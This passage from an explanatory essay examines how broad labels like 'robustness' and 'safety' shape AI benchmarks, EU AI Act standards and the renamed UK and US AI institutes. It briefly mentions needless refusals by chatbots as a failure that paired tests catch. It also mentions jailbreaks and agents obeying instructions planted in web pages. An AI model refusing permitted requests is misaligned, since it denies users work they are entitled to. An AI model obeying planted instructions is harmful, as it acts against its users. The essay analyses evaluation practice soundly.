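| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no compelling case |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
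| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam email |
| Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

The first row matches the usual rules most closely, but the match is still poor because the mathematical limits do not measure what people notice. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change.

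The papers' most common example was a stop sign altered slightly to make a self-driving car miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resisted tiny alterations but misread ordinary signs more often might make the car less safe. Malicious software is another common example, and its writers can change it as much as they like, provided that it still works.

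Later tests showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers reported. Some papers reported that a system did better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This suggests a faulty test, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one.

By the same reasoning, the usual rules have some value for security. A system that fails when an attacker may change very little will also fail when the attacker may change more, so a bad score is a warning. A good score is only weak evidence of safety. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be other good reasons to study tiny changes, such as learning how a model generalises. They also exempt older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which started from real attackers. They object to papers that claim to improve security without describing a plausible attacker.

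Their argument depends on judgement about which attacks are realistic, and they acknowledge that someone may yet find a case where an attack must be undetectable. It also predates today's chatbots. Someone writing a jailbreak can submit any text, so jailbreak tests are closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

DARPA published the GARD call seven months later and complained in much the same way about measures that had little to do with security. So a funder that uses a broad label does not always entrench the easiest test. But GARD's headline scores were based on accuracy under attack, and DARPA named training against small changes as an example of the defence to beat.

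### Three routes into the safety category

The label "safety" can attract work, as "bias" and "security" can. Ren and colleagues write that safetywashing can happen through association with safety researchers, public relations and grant applications.

A paper can count as safety work just because a famous safety researcher is one of its authors, even when other authors could have presented the same results as ordinary capability research. Ren and colleagues call such classifications "sociological rather than scientific". Work on "alignment" may be an example, since it usually counts as safety research even though scores on two common tests of how well chatbots satisfy people's preferences correlated with general capability (78.7% and 62.1%).

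Ren and colleagues add that companies safetywash most when they face public pressure or regulators' attention. All three routes are plausible, but the paper offers no data on how often any of them occurs, and its correlations do not show why anyone chose a benchmark or a label. Researchers could test the effect of association by removing authors' names from papers and asking specialists which ones were about safety. To test the effect of grant applications, they could compare successful proposals with the papers that followed. The closest thing to evidence here is the suspicions of the Dutch sensor researchers, who were guessing at their colleagues' motives.

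If a paper's category depends partly on who wrote it and how they described it, counts of safety research will depend on how the counter searches. Blodgett and colleagues faced this problem even with a narrower subject. Their search for "bias" or "fairness" also returned papers on media bias and on inductive bias (the assumptions built into a learning method), which they discarded. They then followed citations to find relevant papers that used neither keyword. A simple keyword count would have included the irrelevant papers and missed these relevant ones.

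The range of possible answers is wider for safety. The review of 210 safety benchmarks described earlier left "robustness" out of its search terms. Adding that word could have brought in many papers on tiny changes to photographs. Those papers would have raised both the total and the apparent share of safety work devoted to image classifiers, without anyone doing more research.

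## Labels in law, technical standards and government institutes

Researchers can change the label on a paper, but a company that sells AI in the European Union has to meet the requirements named in the law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to have accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

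### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk AI system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). It does not define those three terms, set a level or name a test. Instead, the Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The article does place some types of failure under specific labels. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and names backup systems as a possible remedy. It also covers programs that keep learning after sale and might learn from their own biased outputs. Adversarial examples and poisoned training data come under cybersecurity. NIST also lists adversarial examples among security concerns, but DARPA's GARD programme called resistance to them robustness.

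The duties vary in strictness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, which no company could satisfy if taken literally, because it can nearly always add another backup. In the instructions for use, companies must state a system's accuracy and the measure they used, but Article 15 does not require a figure for robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier work on the Act had given little attention.

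The missing detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's request for the AI standards, a system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

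### Performance under any circumstances

European standards bodies already have one document on robustness, which they adopted from an international text in 2023. It covers neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that it describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, since a program that reads X-rays will fail on a blank film, and Hornischer's argument about gradually altered digits shows that some small changes must alter a classifier's answer.

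Genorma's catalogue entry, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), lists the document as a technical report that gives background on existing methods, though Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. The report creates no presumption of compliance. It sorts the methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered data, formal methods prove a limit mathematically under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement.

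Tamponi and colleagues want anyone who claims robustness to say what must stay stable and under which changes. This shortens Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, on which they build. They add that the answers should depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks many suitable ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a program that spots thieves if it catches most thieves. A robustness test should therefore track harmful videos shown in the first case and thieves missed in the second.

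They also compare two published studies of medical classifiers. One study tested a classifier that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American X-rays. Both studies used similar networks and the same main performance measure, but neither shows how its classifier would do on the other's test.

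Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards to deal with such differences. General standards would set the terms and principles, and a standard for each field, such as health care, would list the relevant disturbances. A shared repository would hold recommended tests, and companies could suggest new ones. They argue that the Commission's request already supports this approach, because the Commission asked for at least a range of technical options that companies can choose from according to a system's purpose.

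The proposal is untried and would be slow to carry out. Committees have struggled to finish even the general standards, and listing all the disturbances for every field would take much longer. Companies might also suggest tests that their own products pass. But a hospital could at least find out from such a standard which disturbances a product had been tested against, which it cannot learn from the word "robust".

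### A classifier at a new hospital

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The company tests it on 1,000 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, then tests it again on the same X-rays with noise added. Later, a hospital with a different scanner tries the program on 1,000 X-rays of its own. In each set, 100 patients have the disease.

| Test | Sick patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy |
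|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 92 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 94.7% |
| Original hospital, noise added | 90 of 100 | 846 of 900 | 93.6% |
| New hospital's scanner | 60 of 100 | 873 of 900 | 93.3% |

The program passes a noise test that allows accuracy to fall by up to two points. On the new scanner, it misses 40 sick patients instead of 8. Yet its accuracy falls by only 1.4 points, because it clears slightly more of the healthy patients, who far outnumber the sick ones. Testing the program's accuracy on the new scanner with the same two-point limit would therefore have missed the problem too.

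AUROC, the measure used in the two medical studies (the AUC described earlier), can also miss failures because it depends only on how the program ranks patients. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, even if many sick patients fell below the cut-off.

Article 15 does not settle whether this program is robust enough. The company could argue that its noise test shows an appropriate level of robustness. A regulator could answer that an unfamiliar scanner is one of the inconsistencies in the environment that the article mentions. The regulator has the better case if the company sells to hospitals in general, but would still have to choose a test and a tolerance. The program and every competing product fail under the "any circumstances" definition.

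Tamponi and colleagues' approach is more helpful because it includes the scanner model among the variations that a medical system may need to withstand. A standard for medical imaging could require tests at several hospitals and set a minimum share of sick patients that the program must find at each.

### Late standards and postponed duties

No such standard exists yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft does well in public consultation, they will skip the usual formal vote and leave any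 comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

The first harmonised standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard does not specify how many scanners a company should test.

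The robustness standard is at an earlier stage. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body DIN, describes a document begun in May 2025 that would have covered accuracy and robustness together. By July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed "transparency" in that document's place and no robustness standard among the committee's major unfinished projects. On 4 August 2026 the committee began separate projects for accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for the two parts. The European Commission had also treated the two as separate subjects in its original request, according to its *General FAQ*.

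The draft standard on cybersecurity, the category in which Article 15 places adversarial examples, went to public consultation on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Standards for resistance to attack are therefore further along than those for resistance to ordinary faults. This fits the claim that work concentrates on whatever is easiest to measure, but security specialists also had a long tradition of standards to build on.

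The EU has postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, cites the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. According to the law firm Cooley, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The tuberculosis program would fall under the later date. Until then, it would still have to meet the EU's medical-device rules, which, as Taylor Wessing notes, already regulate such products in detail.

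The quality-management standard took about a year to go from public consultation to legal effect. At that pace, a robustness draft would need to enter consultation around the start of 2027 to be ready for the first date, although the committee may be able to reuse its earlier work.

### The case for open terms in law

Broad wording can let a law cover new kinds of attack. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. A list of the robustness tests common at the time would have dealt largely with tiny changes to images. Article 15 refers more broadly to outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That wording can cover an instruction planted in a web page, though the drafters probably did not have such an attack in mind.

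A broad word also lets a regulator adapt a requirement to the use, for example by setting a stricter tolerance for a medical program than for an email filter. A general duty also covers failures that a published test misses, which matters because a company can train its model to pass any such test.

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Article 15 follows this practice, so its openness is deliberate.

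Whoever turns a legal term into a test largely decides what the law means. The Commission describes drafting standards as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee but do not draft. The Commission can refuse to approve a finished standard that fails to reflect the law, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to an approved one. But if a standard reflects the law and its drafters followed the proper procedure, the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content.

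That safeguard is weakest when the law is worded broadly. Officials can easily reject a standard that ignores a numerical limit in the law, but they would find it much harder to show that a noise test with a two-point tolerance fails to reflect "an appropriate level" of robustness. If the Commission approved a standard containing only that test, a regulator would have to presume that the tuberculosis program was robust enough unless it could show otherwise.

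The Commission's reply followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that says a few large companies dominate the drafting. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. The finished standards are also under copyright, so researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness, as Tamponi and colleagues point out. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness about how the organisations develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

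Delaying the duty because the standards were late suggests that legal terms such as "robustness" depend heavily on tests in practice. Defenders of open terms can correctly reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company may prove compliance in some other way, and that courts have the final say on what the law means. But if companies and regulators could readily have applied "robustness" without a standard, the late standards would have been a weaker reason for the delay. The argument for a broad word in the law is therefore strongest when the drafting of the test is open to scrutiny and the test is easy to revise.

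### Two renamed institutes

Governments have also renamed their own testing bodies, which offers a rough natural experiment on the effect of a word. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding plan covered weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of human control, and harms to society such as biased output and discrimination.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Yet Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change.

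The institute's publications mostly support Kyle's claim. In May 2024 it reported on language models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents and their resistance to jailbreaks. Its December 2025 review of trends covered all four subjects again, as well as persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), which goes well beyond crime and weapons. Bias is the subject it has most clearly dropped, after describing early findings on it in February 2024.

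The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, began to change its priorities before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside researchers. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked for, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now included testing for national-security risks, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome regulation abroad.

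Here too, some tests continued under the new name. In January 2025 the institute published work on whether agents obey planted instructions. That September the renamed centre tested for the same failure in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it also compared the models' costs and checked how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which the earlier tests had not done.

Neither case isolates the effect of the word, because each government announced new priorities along with the new name. The details suggest that policy explains most of the change. In the United States, the reported change to the agreements came about three months before the renaming. The two governments also chose different words, yet both moved away from fairness between social groups and both kept testing whether AI models can help with weapons and hacking. "Standards and innovation" doesn't refer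 to biological weapons, so the name can hardly explain why those tests continued. The new interest in Chinese models follows directly from the instruction to assess foreign systems.

The American agreements also kept the word "bias" while changing its meaning. "Ideological bias" usually refers to a model's political slant, whereas "AI fairness" usually concerns how a system treats different groups of people. A model could be politically even-handed and still rank job applicants differently by race. Someone who counted mentions of "bias" before and after March 2025 could miss this change.

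A name might still have slower effects. Staff at an institute for AI security who wanted to study unfair hiring would have to explain why the subject belonged there, and specialists in discrimination might not apply for jobs. Researchers could look for these effects by comparing the British institute's recruitment and choice of projects with those of institutes that kept the word "safety", such as Japan's, while allowing for differences in government policy.

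## Whether labels are the cause, and whether to keep them

As with the two renamed institutes, it is hard to tell whether umbrella terms steer AI safety research or something else does. The first three premises of the claim have fair support. Failures under one label often diverge, specialists have used one word for several problems as if it named one, and money and credit have followed labels, although the best evidence for the third premise comes from nanotechnology. The fourth premise is that labels cause researchers to focus on whatever is easiest to measure and claim progress on everything the label covers. Researchers do focus on what is easiest to measure, but at least five other causes could have the same effect.

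### Rival explanations

Each rival makes a prediction that does not follow from the label explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Cheap data | Researchers crowd onto a few datasets even when their subject has a narrow name |
| Automatic scoring | Tests that need human judges are rare under every label |
| Leaderboards | Researchers abandon a test once all the leading models do well on it, though the label stays the same |
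| Company needs | Companies that use the same word test different things, depending on their products and policies |
| Publication pressure | Academics depend on published tests more than product teams do |

The first prediction has good support. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020 in 133 communities, each formed around a task such as face recognition or image generation. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all of a community's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Three datasets with 8, 1 and 1 uses would score 0.7. By 2020 the median community scored 0.60, and concentration had risen since 2015, even after allowing for each community's size and age.

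In half of the communities, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for a different task. Only about 7% of papers on image generation tested their programs on data made for that task. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed but used the new ones less, so a shortage of suitable data was not the reason. Part of the appeal of an established dataset is that, like a leaderboard, it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones.

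Language research was less extreme, with borrowed datasets making up less than 27.4% of use in half of its communities. But when Bean and colleagues later reviewed language-model benchmarks, they found that 42.6% took at least some questions from an existing benchmark. They also found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching with a fixed solution, while 13.0% used human ratings. Their review covers subjects from code to medicine, so the preference for automatic scoring is not limited to safety or similar labels.

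The finding that benchmarks agree more when they share a scoring format than when they share a label also counts against the idea that labels strongly influence what tests measure. If the word "refusal" had led designers to measure one quality, tests of refusal should have agreed with each other whatever their format. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores and not the designers' reasons. Desai and colleagues also included only public tests that a computer could score after a single exchange, so they could not examine the tests that automatic scoring had discouraged people from building.

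Interviews in *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) show signs of publication pressure. The 19 interviewees, all in the United States, had used benchmarks or decided against them. One said that an academic paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published, and another said that the goal in academia is to raise the score. People who worked on products treated benchmarks differently. A bad score could end a project, but one developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product. Both groups use words such as "safety", so the label alone would not predict this difference.

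One of the product researchers, who built safety tests, found public tests unsuitable because the company had its own policy on what counted as safe. This supports the explanation based on company needs. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, also supports it, reporting that model developers used only a small fraction of the datasets and chose them in idiosyncratic ways. The datasets were free, so cost cannot explain the choice.

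Companies can also influence a test whose label is much more specific than "trustworthiness", such as "mathematics". *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. The two companies involved kept the arrangement secret until the model was announced.

#### What the rivals leave unexplained

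The rival explanations account for the first half of the fourth premise much better than the second. Easy access to data can explain why a researcher tests a classifier on noisy pictures, but not why the researcher then reports progress on "robustness" when "resistance to noise" would be accurate. The researcher may want attention, but the wider claim is plausible only because the word "robustness" covers both resistance to noise and the broader property.

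The neglect of distribution shift is also hard to explain by price and convenience alone. Researchers had already published datasets for it, many of which can be scored automatically by plain accuracy. Safety researchers could have borrowed these, as researchers often do, yet only five of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues dealt with neglected problems of this kind. The obvious difference is that the earlier work was labelled "robustness". Yu and colleagues want safety researchers to adopt it, and they cite CARNOVEL, a benchmark that presents failure on unfamiliar data as a danger and not merely as poor performance.

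But because of the review's search terms, this may show only that labels determine where people look for research, not whether anyone does it. There is also a technical explanation. Distribution shift is easy to define for a program trained on X-rays from one hospital, but harder for a chatbot trained on much of the Internet.

A conference could directly test how wording affects reviewers by sending them the same paper under one of two titles, one with "robustness" and the other with "resistance to blur". It could then compare their scores and their summaries of what the paper showed.

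### What benchmark developers say

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one in a university. The developers hoped people would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they did not know whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether any company had adopted it.

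None of the five developers used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry described constantly changing internal tests that combined attacks by testers, records of real conversations and user complaints. Only one developer regularly updated a published benchmark. This developer assumed that AI companies would soon train their models on any published question, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had made no updates and planned none, mostly because the work was expensive and brought little reward.

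The developers also disagreed about what a safety score should represent when human judges differ. One had repeatedly trained mental-health experts, who struggled to agree on what counted as harm even within their own speciality. Another thought that such disagreement was informative, because people in different countries recognise different stereotypes, and that a benchmark should record the range of views.

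Five interviews can show that a situation exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues found their participants mainly through professional contacts and social media. Even if they had drawn their four industry developers at random and all four had said they did not use published benchmarks, the true share of such developers could still have been as low as 47%, since at that share four people in a row would give that answer about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). People may also describe their own work flatteringly. Nobody asked the five whether the word "safety" had influenced what they chose to measure, so the interviews are only indirect evidence on whether labels are the cause.

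Still, they agree with the larger set of interviews by Hardy and colleagues that published benchmarks influence papers more than products. If that is generally true, counts of published benchmarks are a poor guide to what companies test, and companies may check for problems that the literature misses. Badly labelled benchmarks would then mostly harm research and public claims. That harm can be serious, because buyers, journalists and regulators usually see only the published scores. Li and colleagues report that outsiders rarely get to examine companies' internal tests. Those tests may have the same faults, since a company that defines "safety" by its own policy can leave out a failure as easily as an academic can.

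### The case for keeping broad labels

A vague word can help people work together when they want different things. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment limits where species live. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and wanted to preserve the state's wildlife, trappers and farmers wanted to be paid, and the university wanted to serve the people of California. They never had to agree on a theory, or even on why the collection mattered.

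Star and Griesemer attribute this to what they call boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. California itself was one. The amateurs' maps showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. The idea of a species was another, and Star and Griesemer think its vagueness made it adaptable.

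The term "AI safety" may work similarly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) urges competing countries and companies to cooperate on areas such as risk evaluations and ways to verify what others are doing. Governments may be able to agree on these even if they would never agree on everything that makes AI safe, and demanding an exact definition at the start could end the discussion.

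The museum relied on standard methods as well as loose concepts. Grinnell made collectors follow fixed rules and record in a standard notebook where and when they had caught each animal. Star and Griesemer judge that these methods were necessary but not sufficient. Star later complained, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* ("This is not a boundary object"), that people had focused on flexible meaning and ignored the rest of the theory, including the way groups move between a loose shared version and precise local ones. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) notes the criticism that "boundary object" has itself become a catch-all. The theory therefore supports keeping a word like "robustness" only if researchers also write down, in a common form, what each of them means by it.

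In research, as in law, broad wording can also cover failures that nobody has yet identified. Researchers could treat jailbreaks and planted instructions as "robustness" problems without first founding a new field. If the early tests had been called tests of "resistance to small changes in pixels", the first people to study jailbreaks would have had to find their own reviewers and funders.

Another argument is that dividing a field can leave some problems with no group responsible for them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a structural divide between safety and ethics researchers. The safety group has tended to study technical guarantees and long-term risks to humanity. The paper recommends shared research programmes and venues to bring the two groups together. Both groups have reason to study whether a system should attempt a task that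 carries some risk of harm, so each may leave that question to the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the boundaries of AI safety affect whose concerns are heard when institutions discuss it. A narrow definition could exclude people who study discrimination.

But merging fields under one label also has dangers, since the richer group may get more say over what the label means. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) warns that unification from above could lead to academic gatekeeping. One participant in its expert interviews felt that a conference meant for both communities still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

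### The case for splitting them

The best reason to use narrower names is that a narrow claim can be shown to be false. If a company says its classifier loses no more than ten points of accuracy under a stated amount of blur, anyone with the classifier and some blurred pictures can check. If it says only that the classifier is robust, it can answer a bad result by saying it meant another kind of robustness.

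Narrow names also make it harder for a paper on resistance to blur, for example, to pass as progress against jailbreaks. And they suit the people who have to act on the results, as the narrow check for unfair test questions did. Several practitioners whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed wanted tests of the particular task they had in mind. One compared a general benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

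Splitting an umbrella term into narrower ones does not stop researchers from measuring what is convenient. Koch and colleagues found that researchers in face recognition, a narrow subject, relied on a handful of datasets, two of which their creators later withdrew. Researchers who work from a list of narrow terms can also miss dangers that are not on it.

The arguments for keeping broad labels mostly apply to the names of fields, conferences and funding programmes, where people need to find one another and leave room for surprises, while the arguments for splitting them mostly apply to results. A researcher can attend a workshop on robustness and still report a finding about blur. But researchers tend to reuse the workshop's broad term in the titles of their papers, and companies then repeat it in their announcements.

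### Five remedies compared

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop that from happening. They differ in cost, and each would have caught different problems.

| Remedy | Main cost | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quality that stays stable and the changes allowed | A few sentences | Two classifiers called robust, one resisting noise and the other attack | Bias scores that rise with reasoning ability |
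| Report the capabilities correlation | Ability scores for a few dozen models | Bias scores that rise with reasoning ability | Many needless refusals |
| Pair each test with its opposite | A second set of questions | Needless refusals | The attack-trained classifier's weakness on blur |
| Audit the dimensions before publishing one score | Results on every question for many models | Copyright questions mixed with dangerous requests | Failures that no question covers |
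| State what is left out | A paragraph | Trust scores that ignore accountability | Failures nobody has thought of |

Naming the quality that should stay stable and the changes allowed is the easiest remedy that makes a claim checkable. Bean and colleagues recommend something similar in their checklist, where they advise designers to define the concept precisely and state the definition's scope. When specialists disagree about a concept, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Most designers already give some definition, so the improvement would have to come from making it exact, and even an exact definition does not show that the score measures the concept.

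A capabilities correlation helps with that second problem. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on an advanced chip to test their 53 models. They have released the data, so the designer of a new test can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings using much less computing time. They also suggest statistically removing the main component that benchmarks share before comparing them, which would show whether two safety tests still agree after general ability is accounted for. The correlation needs updating as models change.

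Pairing opposites takes more work because someone has to write a second set of questions and check that they are harmless or call for a different answer. The extra work is worthwhile when fixing one failure can cause another, as with refusal and over-refusal. The same method would improve a privacy test, which could check that a model that won't reveal a private person's telephone number still gives out a hospital's. But some failures have no obvious opposite, and the noise-trained and attack-trained classifiers differed in ways that a paired test of either skill would not have revealed.

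An audit of dimensions can take little work if the results are already public. Stewart and colleagues worked entirely from scores that the HELM Safety leaderboard had published for each question. They could reject the idea of a single trait but couldn't settle how many there were, because formulas that allowed anything from two to ten traits, without specifying which questions belonged to which trait, predicted the held-back results about equally well. Most benchmarks would have to publish more data before they could be audited this way. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without results for each question, nobody can work out what drives a benchmark's scores, so any claim based on those scores lacks justification.

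Stating what a benchmark leaves out takes almost no effort, but Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined did so explicitly. Their example is a jailbreak test that openly excludes manipulation over several turns of conversation. A company planning to release a chatbot would then know to test for this separately. As with the instructions for BBQ, however, later users may report the score without the statement.

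The two written statements take so little work that journals and conferences could require them of every paper now. Extra funding would be most useful for paired tests, because they produce evidence about a failure that nobody was measuring. The capabilities correlation and the audit should come before anyone uses a score to rank models or announces it as progress.

If publication pressure and leaderboards are the main causes, asking researchers to choose better words will achieve little unless their careers also benefit. Koch and colleagues welcomed a new section for datasets at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because it rewards people for building tests. They doubted it would be enough, since researchers had been ignoring many existing datasets. They also called for funding to help people at poorer institutions build good ones.

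The five remedies can affect a company's internal tests only if the company cooperates. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a general description of how they evaluate safety, and suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on which benchmarks they use. Benchmark developers would then have a reason to fix the benchmarks people rely on and retire the rest.
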